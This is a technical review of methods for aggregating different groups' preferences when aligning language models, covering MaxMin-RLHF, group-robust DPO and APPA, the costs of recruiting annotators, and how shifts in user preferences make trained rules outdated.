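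The same method can reach the max-min policy, because that policy is also the average-rule policy for some set of weights. *MPO* (2025) proposes a post-processing framework for mixing policies, and criticises reinforcement learning on several competing rewards as unstable and computationally demanding. However, the developer has to store every group's policy and run them all to write a response. A practical system might mix their probabilities one token at a time, which only approximates the formula for whole responses.

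A developer can use an aggregation rule to choose among finished responses, as Bakker and colleagues did when they picked one of 16 drafts. The developer can change the rule from one request to the next, but every request requires several drafts and a full set of scores, and no rule can select a compromise that the policy did not generate.

### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the max-min rule to rewards. It first proves that a single reward model must fail some groups. It derives a minimum for how much a group loses under the policy that model produces, compared with a policy trained for that group alone. This minimum is larger for groups with more distinctive preferences and is proportional to $(1-\text{share})/\beta^2$, where share is the group's fraction of the population. A group with 10% of the population therefore has a minimum loss 1.8 times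 that of an equally distinctive group with 50%, and halving $\beta$ quadruples both minimums.

The method doesn't require advance information about who belongs to which group, but it does require a record of which comparisons came from the same person.

1. The developer sets the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
2. For each person, every reward model gives a probability to each choice the person made. The developer multiplies these probabilities together and assigns the person to the group whose model gives the highest product.
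3. Each reward model trains on the comparisons of the people assigned to it. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the assignments settle.
4. The policy writes responses, and the developer computes each group's mean reward.
5. The policy trains to raise the reward of the group with the lowest mean, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until training ends.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of expectation–maximization (EM), a standard way to fit a model when some data is missing, in this case each person's group. Step 5 uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy.

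Suppose a person made three choices, to which one group's reward model gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and another's gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. The products are 0.34 and 0.12, so the person is assigned to the first group. Three choices are not much evidence. If two groups had opposite preferences on every pair, and members followed their group's preference 73% of the time, even perfect reward models would misassign 18% of people after three comparisons. After 19 comparisons, the median in PRISM, the error would fall to about 2%. But if the groups disagreed on only a quarter of the pairs, about five of the 19 comparisons would help distinguish them, and the error would be 12%.

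Step 4 compares Bradley–Terry scores across groups, but those scores have no common zero. Adding an arbitrary 5 points to one group's scores could stop that group from ever counting as worst off. The published method has no step for putting the reward models on a common scale. A developer who uses the method should add one, for example by measuring each group's improvement over the starting model, though the groups' units would still differ.

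The experiments are now mainly of historical interest. In the smaller one, the researchers trained GPT-2, a model from 2019, to write film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% wanted positive reviews and the other 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min method produced short, positive ones. The groups' wishes were compatible, so the result doesn't show what happens when pleasing one group means displeasing another.

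The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. Each of three datasets combined 30 simulated people from each of two groups. The EM steps assigned everyone to the correct group by the fourth round. The researchers also trained single reward models on mixtures in which one group was up to ten times the size of the other. With equal groups, the single model predicted the two groups' choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. At a ratio of ten to one, accuracy for the smaller group was 42%, worse than guessing.

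The table gives the percentage of comparisons, judged by GPT-4, that each trained policy won against the original model. The number before the slash is for the group that was larger in the uneven mixture, and the number after it is for the other group.

| Dataset | Max-min | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
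| P2 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| P3 | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

The smaller group did 10 to 15 points better under max-min than under the single reward trained on ten-to-one data. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe training the max-min reward models on equal numbers from each group, so this gap reflects both the rule and the more balanced data. Against a single reward trained on equal groups, the gain was 2 to 8 points. Each policy answered only 50 test prompts, which gives a standard error of about 7 points, so most of that gain could be chance.

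The larger group lost nothing noticeable in any dataset. One likely reason is that the groups often agreed. If they had disagreed about every pair, a single reward model could not have averaged more than 50% accuracy across equal groups. It averaged 69% on P1, so the groups must have agreed on at least 37% of the pairs.

### One reward per person, and a worst-group version of DPO

Park and colleagues estimate a reward model for every person. Few people supply enough comparisons to train a separate network, so all the models share one network that converts a response into a short list of features. Each person has their own weights on those features, so with ten features the developer estimates only ten numbers per person. If there is too little data even for that, the method sorts people into clusters and fits one set of weights to each cluster. The developer then combines the scores using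 the log-exponential formula with a fixed $\alpha$ and trains a policy on the result.

According to *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), Park and colleagues tested this on one task, text summarisation, with five values of $\alpha$ set by hand, from minus infinity to plus infinity. To counter misreporting, Park and colleagues also propose that each labeller state a probability for every answer instead of choosing one, and bear a cost calculated to make honesty the best strategy. That would be easier to arrange with paid annotators than with volunteers in a public consultation.

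Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) apply a worst-group objective to DPO, without separate reward models, in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. They abbreviate the method as GRPO, but this usually stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. In DeepSeek's method, the group is a set of responses to one prompt, not a group of people, and training rewards each response according to how it compares with the others in the set.

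Ramesh and colleagues give each group a starting weight. At each training step, they draw a comparison, compute its DPO loss, and multiply the weight of the group it came from by an exponential of that loss, with a correction so that large groups don't gain weight just by appearing more often. They then rescale the weights to sum to 1 and update the policy in proportion to the group's new weight. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, one has an average loss 1 point higher than the other's, and the step size is 0.1. After ten steps the group with the higher loss will typically have 73% of the weight, and after 50 steps more than 99%, unless its loss has fallen.

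A high loss does not always mean that the policy serves a group badly. If a group's members choose one answer 60% of the time and the other 40%, the loss cannot fall below 0.67 on average, however well the model fits them. For a group that splits 90 to 10, the minimum is 0.33. The method could therefore keep adding weight to a group whose members disagree or answer carelessly, leaving less weight for a group it could still help.

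The method also adds a group label to each prompt, so the model can give each group a different answer. The weights therefore mainly determine how much training effort each group receives. They don't determine which answer to give when everyone must get the same one, and the deployed system has to know each user's group. Ramesh and colleagues report that, in tests on survey opinions from several countries, the method improved results for the worst-served groups and narrowed the gaps in loss between groups. They also warn that a pure worst-group objective may lower average performance, and describe a version that balances worst-group and average performance.

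### The December 2025 comparison

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared four rules on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. It used 2,554 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys and treated each country as a group. In separate tasks, the model estimates what percentage of people would choose each option and ranks the options from most to least popular. The prompt asks about "a typical group" without naming a country, so the model gives one answer for all countries.

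The setup is federated, meaning each group keeps its own data and sends only scores to the server that trains the policy. PluralLLM, a smaller model trained on the survey data and then frozen, predicted each country's responses. The reward measured how closely the policy's answer matched that prediction, with no human scoring. These rewards are on the same scale for every country, which avoids the problem with Bradley–Terry scores.

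Suppose 90% of people in one country and 10% in another would answer yes to a yes-or-no question. Each country's score is 1 minus the distance between its percentage and the model's. If the model's percentage is 50%, both countries score 0.6. If it is 80%, one country scores 0.9 and the other 0.3, which also averages 0.6. The average rule rates all percentages from 10% to 90% equally, while the max-min rule selects 50%.

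In the experiment, though, the rules produced very similar results when the model estimated percentages. With a reward based on this kind of distance, the average, max-min and adaptive rules all reached an average distance of 0.05, and 0.06 for the worst-served country. Even a rule that rewarded only the best-served country reached 0.07 for the worst-served one. This suggests that the countries' answers were too similar to test the rules rigorously, and Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may be relatively easy to align across groups.

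The adaptive rule gives more weight to groups with low past scores, but switches to plain averaging when a fairness index reaches 0.9. For each question, the index is 1 / (1 + (SD / mean)²), where SD and mean are the standard deviation and mean of the groups' scores. Two countries with scores of 0.8 and 0.4 have an index of exactly 0.9, so the rule can treat groups as equally served when one scores half as much as the other. This probably explains why the adaptive and average rules have the same results in many of the tests.

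The ranking task shows larger differences, but they don't favour the adaptive rule for the worst-served country. The Borda score used here gives credit for each option in the correct position, with more credit near the top. Models trained on it had these results:

| Rule | Average score | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Max-min | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |
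| Best-served country only | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-group score, but its results table lists that figure as the average. The averaging rule did slightly better than the adaptive rule for the worst-served country.

### APPA

*APPA* (Adaptive Preference Pluralistic Alignment) is the same team's follow-up, published in April 2026. It raises the threshold for averaging from 0.9 to 0.99. At 0.99, two groups could have scores of 0.66 and 0.54.

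1. The policy answers a batch of questions, and each group's predictor scores every answer from 0 to 1.
2. The server gives each group a weight based on its score history $h_g$ from earlier rounds:

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_k e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}}$$

3. If the fairness index is at least 0.99, the combined reward is the mean of the groups' scores. Otherwise it is $\log\big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\big)$, where $r_g$ is group $g$'s score for the answer and $N$ is the number of groups.
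4. PPO updates the policy using the combined reward. Producing the required output format counts for 15% of the reward, so that the policy doesn't drift into unreadable answers.
5. The server updates each group's history to 80% of its old value plus 20% of the group's mean score in this round.

A group whose history is 0.1 lower than another's gets 2.7 times the weight. If three groups have histories of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.60, their weights are 10%, 16% and 74%. Suppose the third group's mean score in the next round is 0.70, and the other two groups' mean scores match their histories. The third group's history then rises to 0.62 and its weight falls to 70%. Because the history changes slowly, a single unusual batch doesn't redirect training.

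The formula in step 3 looks like the log-exponential family but works much more like a weighted average, because the exponents are all below 1. In the example, a small rise in the third group's score adds about ten times as much to the combined reward as the same rise in the first group's. The weights provide this protection, since a positive $\alpha$ in Park and colleagues' original formula favours groups that are already satisfied. Because each group has one weight for all questions, a country that does well overall gets no extra help on a subject where the policy serves it badly.

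Srewa and colleagues tested APPA on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B, which have 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. They used the same international questions, from GlobalOpinionQA, and added OpinionQA, which groups Americans by characteristics such as religion, income and party. The three models, two datasets and two tasks give 12 combinations. The table shows the worst-group scores for 11 of them, with the highest in bold.

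| Dataset and task | Model | Average | Max-min | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, percentages | Gemma | 0.812 | 0.808 | **0.843** |
| | Llama | 0.802 | 0.801 | **0.834** |
| | Qwen | 0.706 | 0.786 | **0.809** |
| GlobalOpinionQA, ranking | Gemma | 0.359 | 0.420 | **0.461** |
| | Llama | 0.417 | 0.431 | **0.487** |
| | Qwen | 0.353 | 0.409 | **0.429** |
| OpinionQA, percentages | Gemma | 0.823 | 0.828 | **0.842** |
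| | Llama | 0.824 | 0.811 | **0.841** |
| OpinionQA, ranking | Gemma | 0.309 | 0.312 | **0.315** |
| | Llama | 0.270 | **0.294** | 0.285 |
| | Qwen | 0.210 | **0.237** | 0.230 |

APPA's worst-group score was higher than averaging's in every comparison. The paper's headline gain of "up to 28%" matches Gemma's ranking result on GlobalOpinionQA, where averaging scored 0.359 and APPA scored 0.461. The median gain in the table is about 6%. The 28% gain also looks less impressive because the original Gemma model scored 0.434 before any of this training. An initial stage of training on the most common answer to each question had lowered its score to 0.329, so much of APPA's gain made up for that drop. Averaging left the worst-served country worse off than the original model did.

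Srewa and colleagues report the remaining combination, Qwen's percentages on OpinionQA, as the notable exception. Max-min had an average score of 0.823 there, and APPA had 0.780. The researchers suggest that a model this small may respond too weakly to the reward for the weights to have much effect. Max-min also had better worst-group scores than APPA in two of the three OpinionQA ranking tests, though by less than 0.01 each time.

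APPA beat the average rule on the average score itself in 10 of the 11 combinations in the table, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. A policy that fully maximised the average score could not be beaten on it, so the runs trained with the average rule must have fallen short of the maximum. The differences may therefore reflect how easily PPO learns from each kind of reward as well as the rules' different objectives. The results tables give no error bars, and repeating the runs with a few different random seeds would show how much of the gap is noise.

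Max-min was also at a disadvantage because the researchers applied it to each question separately, but measured success by each group's mean score over all questions. Suppose one policy gives two groups 0.9 and 0.3 on one question, and 0.3 and 0.9 on another, while a second policy gives both groups 0.5 on both questions. The question-by-question rule selects the second policy, because its lowest score on each question is 0.5 instead of 0.3. But the lowest group mean is 0.6 under the first policy and 0.5 under the second. MaxMin-RLHF compares the groups' mean rewards, so it would select the first.

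The fairness index is also less informative than the scores. On GlobalOpinionQA's percentage task, the index for averaging is almost exactly 0.03 lower than the index for max-min for nearly every model and metric, even where the two rules' scores barely differ. The paper doesn't explain this pattern. The index also doesn't measure quality, since it would be 1 if all groups were served equally badly.

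All these results come from models that output percentages or rankings for survey questions. The models never had to write advice, refuse a request or explain a disputed subject. The same frozen predictor supplied both the training rewards and the targets for the final test, so the test would not detect errors in its predictions for a country. The "adaptive" weights change during training according to how well the policy matches those fixed predictions. They stop changing when training ends, and adjusting them for new users would require new data and another training run.

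### Where the groups come from

Srewa et al. and Ramesh et al. specify the groups beforehand. A developer can then explain whom the rule protects, but a rule that compares countries doesn't protect someone whose views differ from those of most people in their country. MaxMin-RLHF infers the groups from people's choices, which can reveal divisions that no demographic label captures. Whether a developer can infer groups this way depends on what data they recorded.

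*Position*, a paper published in 2026, argues that pooled comparisons cannot reveal both how large the groups are and what each group prefers. If 62% of all choices favour answer A, everyone might belong to one group that picks A 62% of the time. Alternatively, 70% of people might pick it 80% of the time and the rest 20% of the time, or two equal groups might pick it 95% and 29% of the time. More data of the same kind would measure the 62% more precisely but would not distinguish these populations. The max-min rule depends on the missing information, because a group that usually rejects A exists in the last two cases but not in the first.

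The paper illustrates this with simulated people in two groups that have opposite preferences about five attributes of a response. When the conflict was strong, the pooled model learned to treat all five attributes as nearly irrelevant. Its mean squared error was 0.008 on the pooled choices and 0.06 to 0.07 on the choices within each group. If those figures refer to predicted probabilities, the typical error was about 9 percentage points for the population and 25 points for either group. A developer who checked only the pooled error would think the model was good. The paper asks researchers to disclose the make-up of the groups, the uncertainty in their estimates for each group, the gap between pooled and within-group error, and how much the results depend on the assumed mixture.

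Longer rankings can help identify groups with different preferences. *MoPLEx* (2026) reports that a mixture of $k$ groups cannot be recovered from rankings of $m$ responses when $m$ is at most $2k-1$, so two groups require rankings of at least four responses and three groups require at least six. The result uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. In a synthetic test with three or four groups, inferring the groups from pairs did no better than random guessing.

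The EM steps in MaxMin-RLHF avoided this limit because they used each person's comparisons together. A developer who deletes the annotator identifiers, or splits long rankings into pairs and shuffles them, loses the information needed to recover the groups.

*MixDPO* (2026) assumes that the strength of people's preferences follows some distribution, and estimates that distribution from the comparisons during training, without dividing people into groups. The paper reports that this preserved the preferences of subgroups better while remaining competitive on average. Training requires no group labels, but a developer still needs them to check the result, because the paper also finds that overall scores can hide differences between subgroups. The argument in *Position* also suggests that an estimate made without knowing who answered will depend partly on the shape of distribution the developer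 assumed.

Even with linked comparisons, the developer must choose the number of groups, and the max-min rule is especially sensitive to that choice. Choosing too few merges a small minority into a larger group, while choosing too many may lead EM to put a handful of careless annotators in a group of their own. No policy can satisfy people who choose at random, and because the max-min rule ignores group size, much of the policy's training may go toward trying to satisfy them. Before training the policy, the developer can check that each group's reward model predicts its members' held-out choices better than a pooled model does, then repeat the clustering with one more group and one fewer to see whether the same people end up worst off.

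## What it costs to prepare the data and the rule in advance

Participants' pay is the easiest cost to find in published projects, and it grows quickly when a developer wants reliable data on small groups. The developer also pays for translation, staff time, ratings that turn out to be unusable, and a training run for each version of the rule it considers.

### What participants earn

Bakker and colleagues paid 3,211 people an average of £15 an hour and put the total cost of the study at about £46,000, or £14.33 per person. That amount would pay for 57 minutes at the average rate, and sessions lasted 45 minutes to an hour, so the total probably includes little besides participants' pay. Salaries and computing would be extra.

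*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports lower pay, at £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Groups that meet live need extra time, because people have to wait for one another. For *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025), an experiment on reasoning in groups of four, the researchers planned a 30-minute task but paid for about 35 minutes to cover the wait.

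Some projects hire fewer people for longer. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) hired eight part-time annotators through a staffing agency, each for 17 hours a week over ten weeks. Zhang and colleagues recruited for Community Alignment through a data-labelling company, which set hourly rates by country and level of education.

| Project | People | Pay | Work per person | Participants' pay in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
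| Bakker and colleagues | 3,211 | £15 an hour | 45–60 minutes | About £46,000 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | £9 an hour | 70 minutes | £15,750 |
| *To Mask or to Mirror* | 748 | £9, plus up to £4 in bonuses | 35 minutes | £6,732 before bonuses |
| *Annotator in the Loop* | 8 | 15–18 dollars an hour, plus bonuses | 170 hours | At least 20,400 dollars |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 28–90 dollars an hour | Median of 67 comparisons | 218,000–700,000 dollars |

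The first total is the researchers' own figure, and the others are pay multiplied by the number of people or hours. The range for Community Alignment also assumes that each comparison took two minutes, so it is only a rough estimate.

Paying the 2,473 people who supplied the Habermas Machine's training data would have cost about £35,000, at £14.33 each. Participants in *Collective Constitutional AI* cast about 38 votes each. If voting took each of them 15 minutes and paid £15 an hour, their total pay was less than £4,000.

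### Discarded data, translation and staff time

Bakker and colleagues used a consistency check to exclude 496 of the 1,524 people who supplied training data and 523 of the 1,687 who tested the models, so the cost per usable participant was about £21. More than half the participants took part only in tests, so about £24,000 of the budget paid for testing.

Keeping a sample balanced can be just as wasteful. Zhang and colleagues gave their recruiter target proportions for age, gender, ethnicity and education, but the first wave of annotators didn't match them. Four months later they ran a second wave aimed at under-represented groups. Even then, balancing by all four traits was too difficult, and the subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity contained only 2,215 of the 3,603 annotators, so each person in it cost about 1.6 times the average.

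Quality control added work. Every annotator completed ten training tasks, and the team removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed checks. Annotators over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. A developer who budgets the same amount for every participant will budget too little for older people, and may then be tempted to recruit fewer of them.

Professional translators put 1,146 prompts into four other languages, for a total of 4,584 translations. To save money, Zhang and colleagues wrote the instructions in English and had annotators explain their choices in English, so that the same staff could audit the work from every country. This excluded people who speak no English, and they warn that the preferences may not represent populations where nobody speaks it.

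Staff time is harder to price. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, moderators reviewed 1,127 statements and rewrote unclear ones where they could. Two people then independently split the statements into separate ideas and resolved their disagreements. At three minutes per statement, the moderators' review would take one person 56 hours. Reading 3,500 candidate questions, as Bakker and colleagues did, would take 58 hours at a minute each.

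### Choosing and testing the rule

Consulting the public about the rule need not cost much. Paying 1,000 people £15 an hour to take a 20-minute survey would cost £5,000. It is harder to write questions that people can answer without knowing the formulas, such as how much a large group should give up to help a small one. Pilots are worth paying for, since the pilots for *Collective Constitutional AI* showed that participants needed example statements.

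The compute needed to compare aggregation rules depends mostly on the stage at which the rule is applied. Testing five values of $\alpha$ with three random seeds each takes 15 policy runs if the rule combines rewards during training, but none if it only chooses among finished responses.

A developer with a separate reward model for each of ten groups also has to train, store and check ten models. Bakker and colleagues needed only one, because theirs worked from each person's written opinion. Reward models can be large. The team spread its 70-billion-parameter reward model over 32 cores of Google's TPU chips, and the model that drafted statements over 64.

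While collecting training data, Bakker and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ at random when choosing which drafts to show. The ratings therefore cover drafts favoured by different rules, and a developer who changes the rule later is less likely to need new ratings. This precaution is inexpensive, and other projects could copy it.

To justify a rule with evidence from people, a developer needs a fairly large trial. Suppose one rule's statements win 55% of comparisons with another's. A trial needs about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If each group of five judges four questions, the trial needs 975 people and costs about £14,000. This calculation treats a group's four judgments as independent, so the trial would really need somewhat more people.

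The table combines these costs for a hypothetical project that needs 300 usable raters from each of ten groups, 1,000 prompts in five languages and a choice between two rules. The translation and staff rates are assumptions.

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Usable participants | 3,000 at £14.33 | £43,000 |
| Participants who fail the consistency check | 1,394 at £14.33 | £20,000 |
| Translation | 4,000 prompts of 30 words, at 10p a word | £12,000 |
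| Moderation and checking of questions | 150 hours at £40 | £6,000 |
| Public consultation on the rule | 1,000 people for 20 minutes | £5,000 |
| Trial comparing the rules | 975 people at £14.33 | £14,000 |
| Reward models | 10 | Depends on the model's size |
| Policy training | 2 rules with 3 random seeds each, so 6 runs | Depends on the model's size |

The total is £100,000 before computing and recruiters' fees. Adding an eleventh group later would cost about £6,300 in participants' pay and require one more reward model. If the developer applies the rule during training, they would also have to repeat the policy runs and probably the trial. For a large model, repeating them could cost far more than the new data.

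### Reaching small groups

The invented budget assumes that members of every group are equally easy to find. If one group makes up 2% of the population and the developer recruits at random, finding 300 members takes about 15,000 recruits, which costs about £215,000 at £14.33 each.

Even that gives only about a 50% chance of reaching 300. For a 95% chance, the developer needs about 16,500 recruits (£236,000). If a third of participants fail the consistency check, getting 300 members who pass takes about 22,000 recruits on average (£315,000). The other recruits still provide useful data, but far more than the developer needs. For example, a group with half the population would have 7,500 people in a sample of 15,000.

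A smaller target saves money but makes the estimates less reliable. If half of 300 people accept a response, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. With 30 people, the number a random sample of 1,500 would contain, it is about 18 points.

Targeted recruitment is much cheaper. The developer could pay 15,000 people 25p each to answer a one-minute screening question, then invite the 300 who belong to the group to the full session, for a total of about £8,000. But the developer has to know which group to look for, and its members have to be willing to identify themselves. Screening can't find a group that only emerges when an algorithm clusters people's choices.

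The groups must also have enough members to recruit. Kirk and colleagues could get samples matched to census data only in the UK and the US. Elsewhere they set up 33 separate country studies and limited how many people they recruited from countries with many available workers.

Combining attributes multiplies the number of groups. Five countries, four age bands and five religious categories make 100 combinations. At 300 people each, a developer would need 30,000 participants and £430,000, even if it recruited only the people it needed. Splitting each combination by gender would double both figures. Random sampling would be impractical for the rarest combinations. If 10% of a country's people are in one age band and 2% belong to one religion, and the two are unrelated, only 0.2% belong to both. Finding 300 of them would require 150,000 recruits in that country alone.

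### How the required sample grows

Brodkey and colleagues have a method that avoids collecting separate data for every combination. In their October 2026 paper, each person supplies one comparison, and it counts towards every listed group that the person belongs to. When the permitted error is small, the number of people $T$ needed for their guarantee is roughly

$$T \approx \frac{64\,R\,H}{p\,\varepsilon^2}$$

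Here $p$ is the smallest group's share of the population. The permitted error $\varepsilon$ is the largest average margin by which members of any group may prefer a fixed alternative to the trained policy. A margin of 0.1 means 55% to 45%. $R$ depends on the number of answers and how the developer pairs them, and $H$ grows with the logarithm of the number of groups.

The required sample grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. With four possible answers, a 95% confidence level and no limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point, going from 10 groups to 1,000 raises the required sample by a factor of about 1.8. Halving the smallest group's share doubles the required sample. A developer can therefore list many large, overlapping groups without collecting much more data, but one very small group can determine the size of the whole study.

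The saving is limited because the guarantee covers only the listed groups. If the list contains women and people over 75, the policy could serve both well on average and still serve women over 75 badly. The developer can add that combination, but it is smaller than either original group, so the required sample grows. Learning a separate policy for every combination would cost far more. Ten yes-or-no attributes can produce 1,024 combinations, and sampling 300 people in each would cost £4.4 million.

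The formula shows how the number of people needed changes, but it is a poor guide to how many are needed in practice. For ten groups, a smallest share of 2% and a margin of 0.1, it requires more than 11 million people to compare four answers to a single prompt. The number is this large because the guarantee has to hold in the worst case. In Brodkey and colleagues' coffee test, the method worked well with one simulated comparison for each survey respondent.

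The 11 million figure also holds only if the developer chooses pairs efficiently, by taking one answer from the current policy and the other at random. Choosing both at random doubles the data required when there are four answers to choose from, and multiplies it by eight when there are 16. But the efficient method updates the policy after every comparison, so the developer can't collect all the data in one batch. The developer also has to know which groups each person belongs to, both during training and when the person uses the system.

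### Ways to economise

The simplest way to save money is to ask fewer people. Kirk and colleagues simulated the effect by drawing panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from PRISM and letting each panel choose its favourite of 21 language models. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that the wider population rated lower on average.

The makeup of the panel also mattered. In the US data, panels of 100 men served the population worse than representative panels of 100 people. Panels of 100 white people appeared to serve the population slightly better on average than representative panels, but they left non-white people worse off. The panels chose among finished models from 2023, so the simulation doesn't show how much a small sample harms training.

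Another approach is to have a model predict most of the labels and pay people only for the ones it is likely to get wrong. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose a way to choose which comparisons to buy. A small model predicts each person's choice from a profile, and three other models make their own predictions. If $\hat p$ is the small model's probability that the person prefers the first response and $\hat\mu$ is the other models' average, the estimated error is

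$$s = \hat\mu(1-\hat p)^2 + (1-\hat\mu)\hat p^2$$

If the small model gives 0.9 and the others average 0.3, the estimated error is 0.57. If they also average 0.9, it is 0.09, so buying the first label is worth about six times as much. The method then gives extra weight to people whose preferences the data represent poorly, and to any group the developer chooses to favour. With the strongest setting in the main experiments, a person whose labels score 0.7 for accuracy gets 2.5 times the weight of someone whose labels score 0.9. The method buys the most valuable label, updates that person's score and repeats until the budget runs out.

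Buying 20% of the labels this way closed 75–86% of the gap in prediction quality between policies trained only on AI labels and policies trained only on true labels, and did better than buying labels at random. But the policy tests used synthetic preferences, with the dataset's own labels in place of human answers. Ding and colleagues also tested the selection step on real survey answers, but didn't train a policy on them.

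The method depends on the models making different mistakes. If all four give one response a 0.9 probability of being preferred and the person prefers the other, the estimated error is 0.09 and the true error is 0.81. A developer using the method would then be unlikely to ask that person. People whose preferences every model predicts wrongly are probably among those a developer most needs to hear from, so it would be wise to spend part of the budget on comparisons chosen at random. The saving may also be smaller than 80%, since the developer still has to recruit people and collect their profiles.

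Fully simulated respondents are even cheaper. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) had a language model answer survey questions as many invented characters. They weighted the characters so that their combined answers matched real survey results on some questions, then tested the weighted mixture on the rest. This cost about US$0.80 per survey, and the mean squared error over 14 rounds of a US survey was 0.014. If the error was measured on the share of people choosing each option, the typical error was about 12 percentage points.

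An error of that size would matter a great deal to a group that makes up 2% of the population. The method also reproduces only population totals, so the characters' weights don't show what any real group thinks, and a developer can't use them to calculate a worst-group score. Fitting separate weights for each group would require real survey results from each one, which brings back the recruitment problem. Simulated respondents are better for piloting questions than for deciding whether a rule protects a minority.

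A developer can also pay outsiders to judge on a group's behalf. For *CommunityBench* (2026), three expert annotators, paid about 15 dollars an hour, decided which of two responses better fitted a written profile of a community, with instructions to rely only on the profile. The developer then doesn't have to find members of the group, but no members are there to correct the profile if it is wrong.

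Reusing old data avoids recruitment costs, but the data may not contain the comparisons a new project needs. PRISM's responses came from models available in 2023, which were instructed to use no more than 50 words. Zhang and colleagues found that many of the responses were too alike to reveal differences in values. A developer can keep the prompts and generate new responses, but then needs new ratings. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge instead of raters. On a hand-labelled sample of 120 comparisons, it was right 86% of the time on traditional against secular values and 78% on survival against self-expression.

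Old ratings are easier to reuse than old rankings because researchers can convert ratings into rankings but not the reverse. Kirk and colleagues chose a sliding scale for PRISM partly for this reason.

Going back to the same people is also difficult. For *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, 530 of the original 1,500 participants returned, and the number of countries of birth fell from 75 to 52. At that rate, a developer who wants to question 300 people again would need to recruit about 850 at the start, which would cost about £12,000. The people who return may also differ from those who don't, so the second sample could misrepresent the group even if it is large enough.

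## What happens when users or their preferences change

A trained model keeps giving the same kinds of answer until someone retrains it, even if its users come to want something else. Preference shift is any difference between the preferences a system was trained on and those of the people who use it later. Five changes can cause it, and each makes a different part of a consensus dataset or aggregation rule outdated.

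### Five changes and what each one invalidates

| What changes | Out of date in a consensus dataset | Out of date in a rule |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of users | The make-up of the groups that rated the statements, and labels merged by majority vote | The groups' weights |
| People's opinions | The ratings and endorsements | The groups' scores |
| The questions people ask | The choice of topics | The reward models' accuracy, if the new questions are unfamiliar |
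| A group arrives that nobody sampled | The claim that everyone can accept the result | The list of groups |
| The system alters its users' preferences | The use of later ratings as independent evidence | The use of higher scores as a sign of better answers |

A change in the mix of users can make consensus less likely even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose four-fifths of users would each accept a statement with 90% probability, and the other fifth with 40% probability. A random group of five would then accept it unanimously 33% of the time. If the less willing users grew to two-fifths of the population, that figure would fall to 17%.

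The Polis score used in *Collective Constitutional AI* counts opinion groups equally whatever their size, so it would not change in this way. It would change if opinions within the groups shifted. Suppose a statement only just reached the cut-off, with about 85% agreement in each of two groups. If agreement in one group later fell to 80%, the statement would drop below the cut-off, but the trained model would go on following it.

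Whether a change is in the mix of users or in their opinions depends partly on how the developer drew the groups. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, points out that novices want different answers once they gain expertise. If the groups are age bands, this changes opinions within each band, and the developer needs new scores. If the groups are instead novices and experts, people have moved from one group to the other, and new weights may be enough. A developer who can predict a change can therefore choose groups that make the later correction easier.

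A group's mean score can fall when its members ask different questions, even if the group and the model stay the same. Suppose a model scores 0.8 with one group on programming questions and 0.3 on religious ones. If 90% of the group's questions are about programming and the rest are about religion, its mean score is 0.75. If the group later asks about the two subjects equally often, the mean falls to 0.55.

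A group that nobody sampled is harder to accommodate, because it has neither a reward model nor a weight to adjust. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) makes the related criticism that developers of systems with several reward models have to specify the set in advance, which makes it difficult to follow changing preferences.

### The three-group example after a change

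In the earlier example, groups A, B and C made up 50%, 30% and 20% of users and scored three responses as follows.

| Response | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average rule chose X, the Nash rule Y and the max-min rule Z. Suppose B stays at 30% of users while members of C gradually replace members of A. Moving from X to Y takes 0.1 from everyone in A and B and gives 0.2 to everyone in C, so the average rule switches to Y once C exceeds one third of users. Similar calculations give the other thresholds.

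| C's share of users | Average | Nash | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 16% | X | X | Z |
| 16% to 33% | X | Y | Z |
| 33% to 55% | Y | Y | Z |
| 55% to 60% | Y | Z | Z |
| 60% to 70% | Z | Z | Z |

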